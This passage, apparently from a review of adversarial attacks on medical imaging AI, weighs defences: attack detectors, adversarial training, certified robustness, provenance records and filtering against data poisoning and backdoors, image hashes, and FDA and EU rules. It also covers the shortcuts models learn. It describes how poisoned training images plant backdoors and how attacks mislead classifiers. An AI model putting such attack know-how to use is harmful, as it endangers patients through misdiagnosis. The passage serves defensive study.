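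The test attacks were also unusually easy to undo because they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. That leaves an image just across the decision boundary, where a little noise can change the diagnosis back. Finlayson's PGD attacks continued past that point and left the models fully confident in the wrong diagnoses. Crawford and colleagues found that slight random changes to photographs rarely undid ordinary PGD attacks. Those changes did not include noise, so the comparison is indirect, but it is a reason to expect a lower detection rate against attacks that continue past the boundary.

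Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also left out failed attacks and images that the model had misdiagnosed before any attack. With all the test images included, the detection rate for one chest X-ray model was 86.1%. Missing a failed attack does no harm, so this lower figure makes the detector look worse than it is. They concede that the detector would work less well on patches, because faint noise barely affects a patch, but they expect radiologists to see one.

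Testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed to account for the detector, is now common elsewhere. Two other detector studies from the same month, *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), include such tests. The radiology detector has not been tested this way, so its 94.8% applies only to attackers who are unaware of it.

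### Ten attacks in a million images

Even a detector that no attacker could evade might be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose it catches 98% of altered images and correctly passes 98% of genuine ones, and ten images in a million are altered. It will catch about ten attacks. It will also flag 2% of the 999,990 genuine images, which makes about 20,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

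s · r / (s · r + (1 − c) · (1 − r)),

where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and r the share of altered images. Here it comes to about 0.05%, or one alarm in 2,000. The table repeats the calculation with other figures, always for ten altered images in a million.

| Who or what checks the images | Altered images found | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with 98% sensitivity and specificity | 9.8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
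| Detector by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | 9.5 | 30,000 | 1 in 3,200 |
| Radiologists studied by Wang and colleagues, for X-rays based on a real one | 3.4 | 76,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Detector with 98% sensitivity and 99.999% specificity | 9.8 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

The row for radiologists is the least realistic because four fifths of the images in that study were synthetic. Doctors who expected almost every X-ray to be genuine would raise fewer false alarms and probably miss more forgeries.

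Someone has to investigate the alarms. The radiologists in Mirsky's study took about ten minutes to read a CT scan, so 20,000 scans would take more than 3,300 hours. Staff who found nothing wrong with the first thousand would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine image in 100,000. An AUC cannot show whether a detector meets that standard, because it isn't measured at a particular threshold.

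The same detector is much more useful where attacks are common. If an insurer suspects a clinic, and 100 of the clinic's 1,000 images are altered, a detector with 98% sensitivity and specificity would flag 98 of them and 18 genuine ones, so about 84% of the alarms would be real. Detectors may therefore suit a fraud investigation better than routine screening of every image in a hospital.

A hospital could also act on an alarm only when a doctor who has read the image independently disagrees with the software. If they disagree on 5% of genuine images, and disagreements are unrelated to alarms, the 20,000 false alarms fall to 1,000. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because borderline images are more sensitive to noise and also more likely to cause disagreement. This filter would also discard true alarms about forged scans, because the doctor and the software tend to agree on them.

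A digital signature avoids most false alarms because it does not depend on whether an image looks suspicious. The scanner uses a secret key to calculate a code from the image, and the radiologist's software checks that code. Any later change to the image, even a faint one, makes the check fail. Ordinary processing such as compression can also break a signature, so each system that legitimately changes the image would have to sign it again. Mirsky and colleagues call signatures the best way to detect their forgeries. The DICOM standard already supports them, but in 2019 the team had never seen a hospital archive use them. A signature would reveal a tumour painted into a finished scan or noise added to the file, but not a sticker on a camera lens or a tooth that a dentist drilled before taking the X-ray, because those are already in the image when the device signs it.

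## Can a diagnostic model be made resistant?

A detector or a digital signature can reveal that someone has altered an image, but it cannot supply the diagnosis. A resistant model would still diagnose the altered image correctly. Researchers have had most success with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done their worst to every image:

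minimum over θ of the average of [maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)], where no pixel of δ exceeds ε.

The training program alternates between attacking the model and training it. For each batch, it holds the weights fixed and runs PGD to find damaging perturbations. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. The new weights have new weaknesses, so the program calculates new perturbations for the next batch.

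Each PGD step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary training step. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* that training with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as much computation as normal training. Dong and colleagues measured a smaller increase for classifiers, from 16 to 54 seconds per pass through a set of retinal photographs, and a larger one for a network that outlines skin lesions, from 14 to 149 seconds. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one.

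The loss of accuracy on unaltered ("clean") images is more serious. The invented linear classifier shows where it comes from. Suppose the average brightness of pixel i differs by dᵢ between diseased and healthy patients. Without an attacker, this pixel widens the gap between the two groups' average scores by |wᵢ| · |dᵢ|. An attacker can use the pixel to lower each diseased patient's score by ε · |wᵢ| and raise each healthy patient's by the same amount, which leaves

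|wᵢ| · (|dᵢ| − 2ε).

At ε = 0.02, the pixel helps only if its brightness differs between the groups by more than 0.04, or about ten brightness levels. Adversarial training pushes the weights of fainter clues towards zero, even though thousands of them together might have improved diagnosis on clean images.

Medical images contain such clues. Mouton and colleagues used them to repeat an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which only faint alterations to the images match the labels. A model trained on the altered images correctly identified 59% of clean tissue images, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine types. On chest X-rays for pneumonia, it was 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

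### Results on medical images

The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training. All the attacks are white-box. The figures are accuracies, except in the last row, which gives AUCs. For the study by Dong and colleagues, the table shows the best of five training methods on a large network.

| Task | Limit (ε) | Clean images, ordinary and adversarial training | Attacked images, ordinary and adversarial training |
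|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue types (Mouton and colleagues) | 4/255 | 88.6%, 76.1% | 0%, 57.5% |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans (Mouton and colleagues) | 4/255 | 82.9%, 72.6% | 0%, 59.0% |
| Retinal photographs, four grades (Dong and colleagues) | 8/255 | 63.7%, 61.2% | 0%, 43.9% |
| Skin lesions, three classes (Dong and colleagues) | 8/255 | 69.6%, 65.2% | 0%, 34.7% |
| Kidney cancer types (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | 0.0015 | 0.960, 0.954 | 0.429, 0.932 |

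Adversarial training clearly helps, because models that were certain to fail under attack now succeed some of the time. But in the first four rows, the error rate under attack is still between 41% and 65%. The kidney result of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues looks much better, but only for attacks limited to changes so small that rounding would erase them.

A small gap between clean and attacked accuracy can also mislead, because a model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would lose no accuracy under attack. In a two-class retinal test by Dong and colleagues, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, one method's accuracy fell only from 55% on clean images to 49% under the strongest attack, mainly because the model had learned so little.

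Dong and colleagues found an exception to the loss of clean accuracy. On chest X-rays with fourteen possible diseases, adversarial training at 4/255 raised the clean AUC from 0.710 to 0.736. They suggest that small perturbations gave the model more varied images to learn from. This is plausible, but they trained on only 8,000 X-rays. Nwadike and colleagues' unpoisoned model reached an AUC of about 0.85 on the full collection, so a developer with plenty of images might gain nothing from adversarial training. Even the adversarially trained model had an AUC of only 0.517 under an attack at 4/255, barely better than guessing.

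Adversarial training protects much better against attackers who lack the model's weights. Dong and colleagues made PGD images on one network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and used them to attack another. Accuracy on the four retinal grades fell from 50.0% to 18.7% with ordinary training, but only from 46.7% to 44.6% with adversarial training. That may be enough to make the attack pointless for an outsider who cannot query the model.

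They also adversarially fine-tuned a version of CLIP on chest X-rays, tested it on three other collections, and concluded that its resistance carried over effectively. The best AUC under attack supports this conclusion on one collection (0.694) but not on another (0.505).

Making models resistant to adversarial examples is an unsolved problem for everyday photographs too. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a method that varies the perturbation limit during training and includes many clean images. On CIFAR-10, one large network classified 94.2% of clean photographs correctly, 89.0% at a perturbation limit of 1/255, and 48.3% at 8/255. The 89.0% figure is encouraging because perturbations of that size had reduced the accuracy of ordinary medical classifiers to almost zero.

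### Separate normalisation for altered images

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, tried to avoid the loss of clean accuracy by changing the network's normalisation layers. These layers rescale the numbers inside a network so that they have a standard average and spread across a batch of images. Clean and altered images have different averages, so a single set of layers has to compromise. Han and colleagues used two sets, one for each kind of image, and shared all the other weights:

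minimise L(θ′, γ; x, y) + maximum over δ of L(θ′, γ′; x + δ, y).

Here θ′ stands for the shared weights, γ for the normalisation of clean images and γ′ for that of altered ones.

When they trained on 191,027 chest X-rays, they found no significant difference between the new model and an ordinary one in AUC, sensitivity or specificity. However, the main test set had only 202 X-rays, and they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, so the test could have missed a modest loss in performance. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the new model was slightly worse at recognising an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and atelectasis. It was also less accurate and less stable on pneumonia, which was present in only 2.4% of the training collection.

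The method also improved maps of the pixels that most influenced each model. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease), and the average for X-rays rose from 0.57 to 2.69.

But Han and colleagues trace the resistance to the second set of normalisation layers, and images don't come labelled as altered or clean. If the software uses the set for clean images every time, an attacker with the weights can target that set directly. Choosing between the sets requires a detection program, which has the weaknesses of all such programs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tried separate normalisation on tissue slides and found that it gave good protection, but no better than ordinary adversarial training.

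### Thirty missed cases

Suppose a programme screens 100,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. A model with a sensitivity of 90% misses 100 of the 1,000 diseased people. If adversarial training lowers the sensitivity to 87%, the model misses 130. It misses these 30 additional people in every such round of screening, even if nobody attacks it.

How many attacks would justify this? Let a be the number of diseased people whose images someone alters to hide the disease, and r the resistant model's sensitivity on those images. If the ordinary model misses every altered image, it misses 100 + 0.9a people in total, while the resistant one misses 130 + (0.87 − r)a. The two are equal when

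a = 30 / (0.03 + r).

If r is 0.6, the resistant model misses fewer people only if attackers hide the disease in at least 48 of the 1,000 patients. Even if attacks had no effect on the resistant model, the minimum would be about 33. Nobody knows how common such attacks are, but it is hard to think of anyone with a reason to hide disease from a screening programme on that scale.

The example leaves out false alarms. If specificity also fell by three percentage points, 2,970 more healthy people would get a positive result. The programme could lower the threshold to find the 30 missed patients, but that would cause even more false alarms. Doctors who read the images independently would find some of the patients the software missed.

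An insurer's payment software is a better candidate for adversarial training, because the people who submit the images have a reason to alter them and the insurer can send doubtful claims to a human reviewer. Dong and colleagues describe the choice between resistance and accuracy on unaltered images as an ethical dilemma, but the right choice can differ between two uses of the same classifier.

Mouton and colleagues tested adversarially trained and ordinary models on images with artificial noise, blur, compression and similar changes. The adversarially trained models did better in four of five tasks. On retinal scans, their accuracy was 61%, compared with 28% for the ordinary model. The gap would probably have been smaller if the ordinary models had been trained on such distorted images. If real differences between hospitals affected the models as these distortions did, a resistant model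 might find more disease at a new hospital even though it found less at the one that supplied its training data.

### A guarantee instead of a test

Researchers can test an adversarially trained model only against the attacks they know. Many defences that passed such tests later failed against stronger attacks. Certified robustness replaces the test with a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given image.

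Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, made this practical for large networks. Their software makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the diagnosis that the classifier gives most often. With two classes, the answer cannot change as long as the total size of the perturbation stays below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

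Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p is a cautious estimate of how often the classifier gives the winning answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance from the center of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The size of the perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The method works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. The two clouds overlap so much that the classifier must give many of the same answers. For example, if σ is 0.25 and 90% of the copies are classified as "no finding", R is 0.32. A perturbation of size 0.1 could reduce the share from 90% to 81% at worst, which leaves the diagnosis unchanged. At 0.32, the share could fall to 50%, so the diagnosis is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

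A guarantee up to 0.32 does not cover even changing every pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray by one brightness level, which is a perturbation of size 224/255, or 0.88. To cover that change with the same noise, the classifier would have to give the same answer for more than 99.97% of the copies.

Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger perturbations but hides more of the image. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues achieved an ordinary accuracy of 67% at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. They classified 49% of photographs correctly with a guarantee against perturbations up to 0.5, and 12% with a guarantee against perturbations up to 3. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. This may help less in medicine, where, as Dong and colleagues note, the signs of disease often cover only a few pixels.

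Certification is also slow. It typically takes tens of thousands of noisy copies of each image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). If the classifier took a hundredth of a second per copy, 50,000 copies would take more than eight minutes. Lin and colleagues replace most of this sampling with a direct calculation, which reduces the computation nearly tenfold.

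### What the guarantee does not cover

A guarantee for small pixel changes does not cover changes that look small to a person but are numerically large. Turning a 20 × 20 pixel patch from black to white is a change of size 20, far beyond any of the limits above. Moving or rotating an image also changes many pixels. If neighbouring pixels typically differ by 0.05, shifting a 224 × 224 X-ray sideways by one pixel produces a change of size about 11.

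Researchers have developed other guarantees for such changes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) mentions an extension to geometric transformations, and *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* proposes a guarantee for differences in shape, size and style. Each guarantee covers only the kinds of change it was designed for, so an attacker can use a different kind.

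A more basic objection, from Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, is that a certificate shows that similar images would get the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. A classifier that called every X-ray healthy would get a perfect certificate for each one. An attacker who has already altered an image can also get a certificate for the false diagnosis. Cullen and colleagues fear that certificates could give hospitals a false sense of security, and add that an attacker who sees the certificates learns where to look for adversarial examples.

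Medical research on certification is at an early stage. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to certify a model's confidence instead of its diagnosis. Ideally, when a model is about 80% confident, about 80% of its diagnoses are correct. They calculated how far an attack could push a model from this ideal. On eight sets of medical images, the calculated limits held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges they checked. When the test images differed from those used for the calculation, the limits for one network held for as few as 23% of the ranges.

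Fillioux and colleagues use the gradient at the original image to estimate how quickly the model's confidence can change. Because the gradient may be much steeper a short distance away, their estimate is useful but not guaranteed to hold, and a hospital should not treat it as proof.

### Keeping poisoned examples out

Adversarial training does not remove a backdoor planted in the training data. The simplest protection against poisoning is a provenance record, which lists who supplied and labelled each image, when, and what happened to it afterwards. The record can't stop a dishonest employee with permission to add images, but it makes the damage easier to limit. In the earlier example of 250 poisoned X-rays among a million, an auditor who found one might miss the other 249. If the record showed that it came from an employee who had contributed 5,000 X-rays, the auditor could check all of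 them in about 83 hours at one minute each.

Data filtering removes suspicious examples before training, such as an X-ray labelled "healthy" whose features resemble those of diseased patients. The filter needn't find every poisoned image, because a backdoor fails if too few remain. Suppose it removes 90% of the 250 poisoned X-rays and 1% of the clean ones. That leaves only 25 poisoned images, but the developer also loses about 10,000 clean ones. If many of these show rare diseases, which a filter is more likely to remove because they look unusual, the model may become worse at recognising them.

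In federated learning, the central server cannot filter the training images because it never receives them. It can still combine the hospitals' changes to the model in a way that limits the effect of extreme values, a method called robust aggregation. In the earlier example, one dishonest hospital among fifty reported a change of 75 and raised the average by 1.5. If the server took the median instead, and the other 49 hospitals reported changes near zero, the result would stay near zero. But a median also discards the changes from an honest hospital with unusual patients, such as a children's hospital. It also gives little protection against an attacker who keeps each change within the normal range.

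*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends randomised smoothing to poisoning by randomising training labels instead of pixels. If a model's answer stays the same under most random changes to the labels, an attacker who changes only a few cannot reverse it. This guarantee doesn't cover a trigger added to the images.

### Comparing independent models

A backdoor in one model should be absent from another that a different team trained on different data. Abtahi and colleagues propose a scheme called MEDLEY that relies on this. In radiology, a hospital would run the current version of a model alongside its two previous versions and models from other companies. Radiologists would review cases in which the current version disagreed with the older ones, especially if the disagreements were concentrated in one group of patients.

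The idea is sensible, but Abtahi and colleagues call the scheme "unvalidated" and say that nobody has assessed its clinical feasibility or how much computing it would need. Unpoisoned models also disagree. If two of them differed on 5% of a million images, radiologists would have 50,000 cases to review, and the attacker's trigger might be in only a handful. A new version should also differ from its predecessors wherever it has improved. And if several companies built their products on the same poisoned foundation model, all of the products could make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it.

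### A fingerprint for each image

Finlayson and colleagues proposed a defence that leaves the classifier unchanged. When a camera or scanner captures an image, a program calculates a hash, a short code that identifies the file. Changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a completely different hash. Before an insurer or hospital relies on a diagnosis, it calculates the hash of the image the classifier received and compares it with the original hash.

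Like a digital signature, a hash reveals any later alteration without reducing diagnostic accuracy. But creating a hash requires no secret key, so an intruder who can replace both the image and its stored hash will escape detection. The hospital must therefore keep the hashes where the people handling the images cannot change them. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that this requires suitable computer systems and suggest extending existing rules for medical laboratories to cover it.

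Compressing an X-ray would also change its hash. A hospital can avoid this by sending the original file and having the classifier's software compress or resize it after the check.

Hashes and signatures can't detect anything done before capture, such as putting a sticker on the lens or choosing a misleading camera angle. A clinic could also print an adversarial image and photograph the print. The check would work best for scans that several parties handle after capture, and worst against a clinic that owns the camera and wants to deceive an insurer.

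Slee objected that such a rule would also stop doctors from correcting the software's mistakes. The objection has some merit, since a doctor may have good reason to crop a photograph or brighten a dark one. A hospital could allow such edits if the doctor recorded them and kept the original, although an insurer might then use the record to refuse the claim. Doctors would still be free to choose the camera angle and explain a case in their own words, and dishonest clinics could exploit this.

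## What do these attacks reveal about models already in clinics?

Samuel Finlayson gave two different answers to this question in March 2019. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, dated 21 March, argues that adversarial examples show that current models "fail to encode key invariants". This means the models have not learned which changes to an image leave the diagnosis the same, so doctors may have reason to distrust them even without an attack. In *Science* the next day, Finlayson and colleagues argued that adversarial noise almost never arises by chance, so a successful attack shows only that someone can manipulate an otherwise effective model.

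These views lead to different predictions about images nobody has tampered with. If a classifier hasn't learned what a disease looks like, it should also fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or a patient has unusual anatomy. If it is only open to manipulation, it should do about as well in the clinic as it did in testing.

### Worst case and average case

The two views rely on different measures of reliability. A model is reliable in the worst case if no change within a set limit makes it fail, and PGD tests this by searching for the most damaging change. It is reliable on average if it usually stays right under the changes that images undergo in everyday use. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, express average-case reliability for an image x as

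R(x) = the probability that f(x + δ) = y.

Here f is the classifier's answer, y is the correct answer, and δ is drawn at random from the disturbances, up to a fixed maximum size, that the image might undergo.

The invented linear classifier from the earlier examples shows how much worst-case and average reliability can differ on a single image. The worst change at ε = 0.02 reversed a healthy patient's diagnosis, but the chance that random noise of the same size would do so is less than one in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰. The *Science* article would lead one to expect this difference.

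But a new X-ray machine may brighten the whole image rather than change each pixel at random. Suppose 55% of the classifier's weights are positive and 45% are negative. Brightening every pixel by 0.15, or about 38 of 255 levels, then raises the score from −1.5 to just above 0, and the software reports a pneumothorax. A radiologist would notice the brighter image and still see healthy lungs. Average-case reliability therefore depends heavily on which disturbances one counts as ordinary.

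Zhang and colleagues measured it on tiles of bowel tissue that a classifier had to sort into nine types. A ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, classified 90.7% of the clean tiles correctly. The table shows the average chance of a correct answer under four kinds of disturbance for this network and the larger ResNet-50.

| Disturbance | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
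| Poor focus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Brightness raised | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Brightness lowered | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

Nobody designed these disturbances to mislead the networks, so the results suggest that models can fail without anyone manipulating them. However, Zhang and colleagues took their test procedure from an earlier benchmark and do not state how strong the blur was, so it may have been strong enough that a laboratory would rescan the slide. The figures also apply only to disturbed images. If 2% of a laboratory's tiles had this much motion blur, the ResNet-18's overall accuracy would fall from 90.7% to 89.7%.

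### Letters, ink and rulers

A model can also fail because it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams trained classifiers on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

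In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it had learned. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the negative ones came from the public collection used for CheXNet. The classifier did very well on new images from these sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost just as much. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so mild cases with clear lungs do not explain it.

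Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues tested the letters' effect by swapping them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's raw score for COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, while the positive image's score fell by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the score by 6.57, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

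Testing a model at another hospital does not always expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either were linked to COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a classifier could use it and still pass the test. The researchers conclude that only a minority of their classifier's performance came from real signs of the disease. They measured the half of its performance that was lost at new hospitals, but not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts. Their training data were also close to the worst possible, and their models were copies of research systems, not products.

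*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) examined a melanoma classifier approved for sale in Europe. Doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink, and the ink made the classifier more likely to label a benign mole malignant. A likely reason is that inked moles in the training images were more often melanomas.

Scale bars, the small rulers on many skin images, can do even more damage. Winkler, Sies and Fink added several designs to images and found that four of them reduced a classifier's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the classifier called every benign lesion malignant. Sensitivity hardly changed, and only two of the four designs significantly lowered the AUC. With the other two, the scores of benign and malignant lesions probably rose together, so the classifier still ranked lesions about as well but its fixed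 threshold was too low. The Thai chest X-ray system seems to have had a similar problem at new hospitals.

The camera also affects how accurate a classifier is. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* tested a classifier on two photographs of each of 350 skin lesions, one taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument with its own light) and one ordinary close-up. The classifier, which had been trained only on dermatoscope images, missed 8 of 106 melanomas in the dermatoscope photographs and 38 of 106 in the close-ups. This is partly a misuse of the software, which wasn't built for close-ups, but a busy clinic could easily make the same mistake.

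### Recognising the scanner

A shortcut can rely on features that aren't visible. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, a newer method in which laser pulses make tissue emit sound waves that a sensor turns into a picture. They compared four machines of the same model and found that the laser energy and sensor noise differed, and that some machines had broken or badly timed sensors.

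They then took patient images from two of the machines and removed as many of these differences as they could. A network trained to tell which machine had produced an image still had an AUC of 1.0. When it received only about 1% of the image area, its AUC was 0.98 with several laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

Recognising the machine is harmless unless it helps predict the diagnosis. To test this, Bender and colleagues trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, and varied how closely the machine was linked to the disease in the training data. They measured the link with φ, which is 0 when there is no link and ±1 when the machine predicts the diagnosis perfectly. If each machine scans half the patients and half of all patients are ill, a φ of ±0.5 means 75% of the patients on one machine are ill and 25% on the other.

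A classifier trained with a link of this strength did well only on test data with the same link or a stronger one. It tended to label patients from one machine as ill and patients from the other as healthy. At the maximum φ, its answer depended on the machine alone. A classifier trained without any link performed consistently on every test set. The network could therefore learn to recognize the disease, but whether it did depended on how the researchers had assembled the training data.

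Hospitals can create such a link by accident, for example by sending the sickest patients to one scanner. According to *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026), earlier researchers found that a pneumonia classifier could identify the hospital system an X-ray came from, and that scanner effects in brain MRI survived a procedure designed to remove them.

### Patients with unusual anatomy

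*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on real images of rare anatomy, such as a sixth finger, a heart on the right side of the chest or two kidneys fused into one. The paper calls these images "natural adversarial anatomy" because they are easy for people but hard for models. They are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since nobody altered the images and the anatomy really is different.

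The benchmark has 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 of typical anatomy, with simple questions such as how many kidneys are visible. The average accuracy of 25 models was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5, the best model on rare anatomy, fell from 80% to 44%, while three medical students fell only from 91% to 83%. Most of the models' wrong answers would have been right for typical anatomy. For patients with a single fused kidney, the models reported two kidneys 96% of the time.

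All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to their successors. Size alone made little difference in one family of models, where the largest had more than a hundred times as many weights as the smallest but accuracy on rare anatomy rose only from 25.0% to 25.9%. Telling the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for most of those tested and lowered it for one.

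Such failures barely affect average accuracy. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, the most common form of fused kidney. If GPT-5's two figures applied to kidney scans, its overall accuracy would be 79.8% instead of 79.9%. No hospital would notice the difference, but a patient with a horseshoe kidney would face the higher error rate at every scan. Researchers have to test the rare group separately to find such weaknesses.

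### Do attacks predict ordinary failures?

Models can fail without an attacker, but adversarial noise may not show which ones will. White-box PGD defeated Finlayson's fairly good chest X-ray model as completely as Ma's poor one, so a hospital couldn't use that test to choose between them.

Realistic changes are more informative. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters on two X-rays, their method was much like a visible-patch attack on a classifier, and it exposed a fault that would also affect ordinary patients. Adding ink or a scale bar to an image tests a model in a similar way. These marks are visible and common enough to matter, and some models react to them much more strongly than others.

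The *Science* article is therefore right about calculated noise, and the FAQ is right that many models haven't learned which changes are irrelevant. The best evidence for the FAQ's claim comes from models that learn shortcuts or do worse at new hospitals, not from PGD. Finlayson would probably agree, since he answers "Nowhere close!" in the FAQ when asked whether attacks are the biggest concern about machine learning in health care. The problems he thinks of first include models that learn accidental features instead of the disease, and changes in the data.

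### Would a resistant model do better at a new hospital?

If adversarial noise and ordinary disturbances exploited the same weakness, adversarial training would protect against both. Mouton and colleagues found some support for this, but only for computer-generated disturbances. On real X-rays from another institution, the adversarially trained model built by Han and colleagues did slightly worse than an ordinary one.

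There is also reason to expect adversarial training to leave some shortcuts in place. In the linear example, an attack takes 2ε off the difference in a pixel's brightness between diseased and healthy patients. If ε = 0.02 and a faint haze in the lungs changes brightness by 0.05, the attack leaves only 0.01 of that difference, or 20%. A white letter that appears mostly on diseased patients' X-rays might change the average brightness of its pixels by 0.5, and 92% of that difference would remain. Adversarial training could therefore make a model rely less on the haze and more on the letter.

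The traces a scanner leaves in its images are often as faint as the haze, so adversarial training might suppress them too. Whether a resistant classifier does better at a new hospital would then depend on which shortcuts the training data contain. This argument rests on a very simple model, and a proper test would compare ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same classifier at many hospitals.

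Other remedies have also done poorly. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* cites comparisons in which training methods designed for unfamiliar data rarely beat ordinary training when researchers chose between models fairly, without using results from the new hospital.

### What manufacturers have to show

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February, sets out the security evidence the agency would like to receive. It replaced a June 2025 version, with revisions to match new quality-management rules, according to RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance*.

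The FDA recommends testing how a device handles unexpected inputs, for example with fuzz testing, which feeds a program random or broken data. It also recommends penetration testing, in which experts try to break in, and asks who the testers were, what they tried and what they found. After release, it recommends that manufacturers repeat security tests regularly, such as once a year. A classifier could pass many such tests and still misdiagnose an adversarial X-ray, because the altered X-ray is a valid file.

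The guidance also distinguishes between worst-case and average-case problems, though not in those terms. A manufacturer may decide not to fix a defect found in ordinary software testing if it rarely matters, but the same defect may need fixing in security testing if someone could exploit it, however unlikely it is to occur by accident. By this logic, manufacturers shouldn't ignore adversarial noise just because it almost never arises naturally.

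Most of this is advice. In the guidance, "should" means recommended but not required, and a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. The law does require makers of "cyber devices" (broadly, devices with software that can connect to the internet) to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices addresses attacks on models more directly. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists the threats named in the draft, including data poisoning and model evasion, the draft's term for adversarial examples. According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations*, the same part of the draft also covers performance drift, a decline in performance that can happen without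 an attack.

This draft was still not final on 22 October 2026, when the security company Blue Goat Cyber reviewed it. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the second of its two lists of planned guidance. In the meantime, manufacturers can use AAMI CR515:2025, a document on threat models for machine-learning devices. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes this document.

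The rules for chatbots are at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices with generative AI and asked for advice on how to assess them. It received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* says offered a wide variety of advice.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that manufacturers must address where appropriate. These rules were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest.

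### Should there be a pass mark?

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 15 sets a pass mark, such as a minimum accuracy under attack. The FDA can impose binding requirements, known as special controls, on a particular type of device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) reports an order that formally sets special controls for software that analyses images from swallowed cameras, to address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. A regulator could in principle add a robustness test to such controls.

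Choosing the pass mark would be difficult. If a regulator required 80% accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255, the adversarially trained tissue and retinal models that Mouton and colleagues built would fail, because both stayed below 60%. If the regulator let manufacturers choose the perturbation limit, they could choose one so small that rounding would erase the attack. A model that passed could still fail against a patch, a rotation or a hidden instruction.

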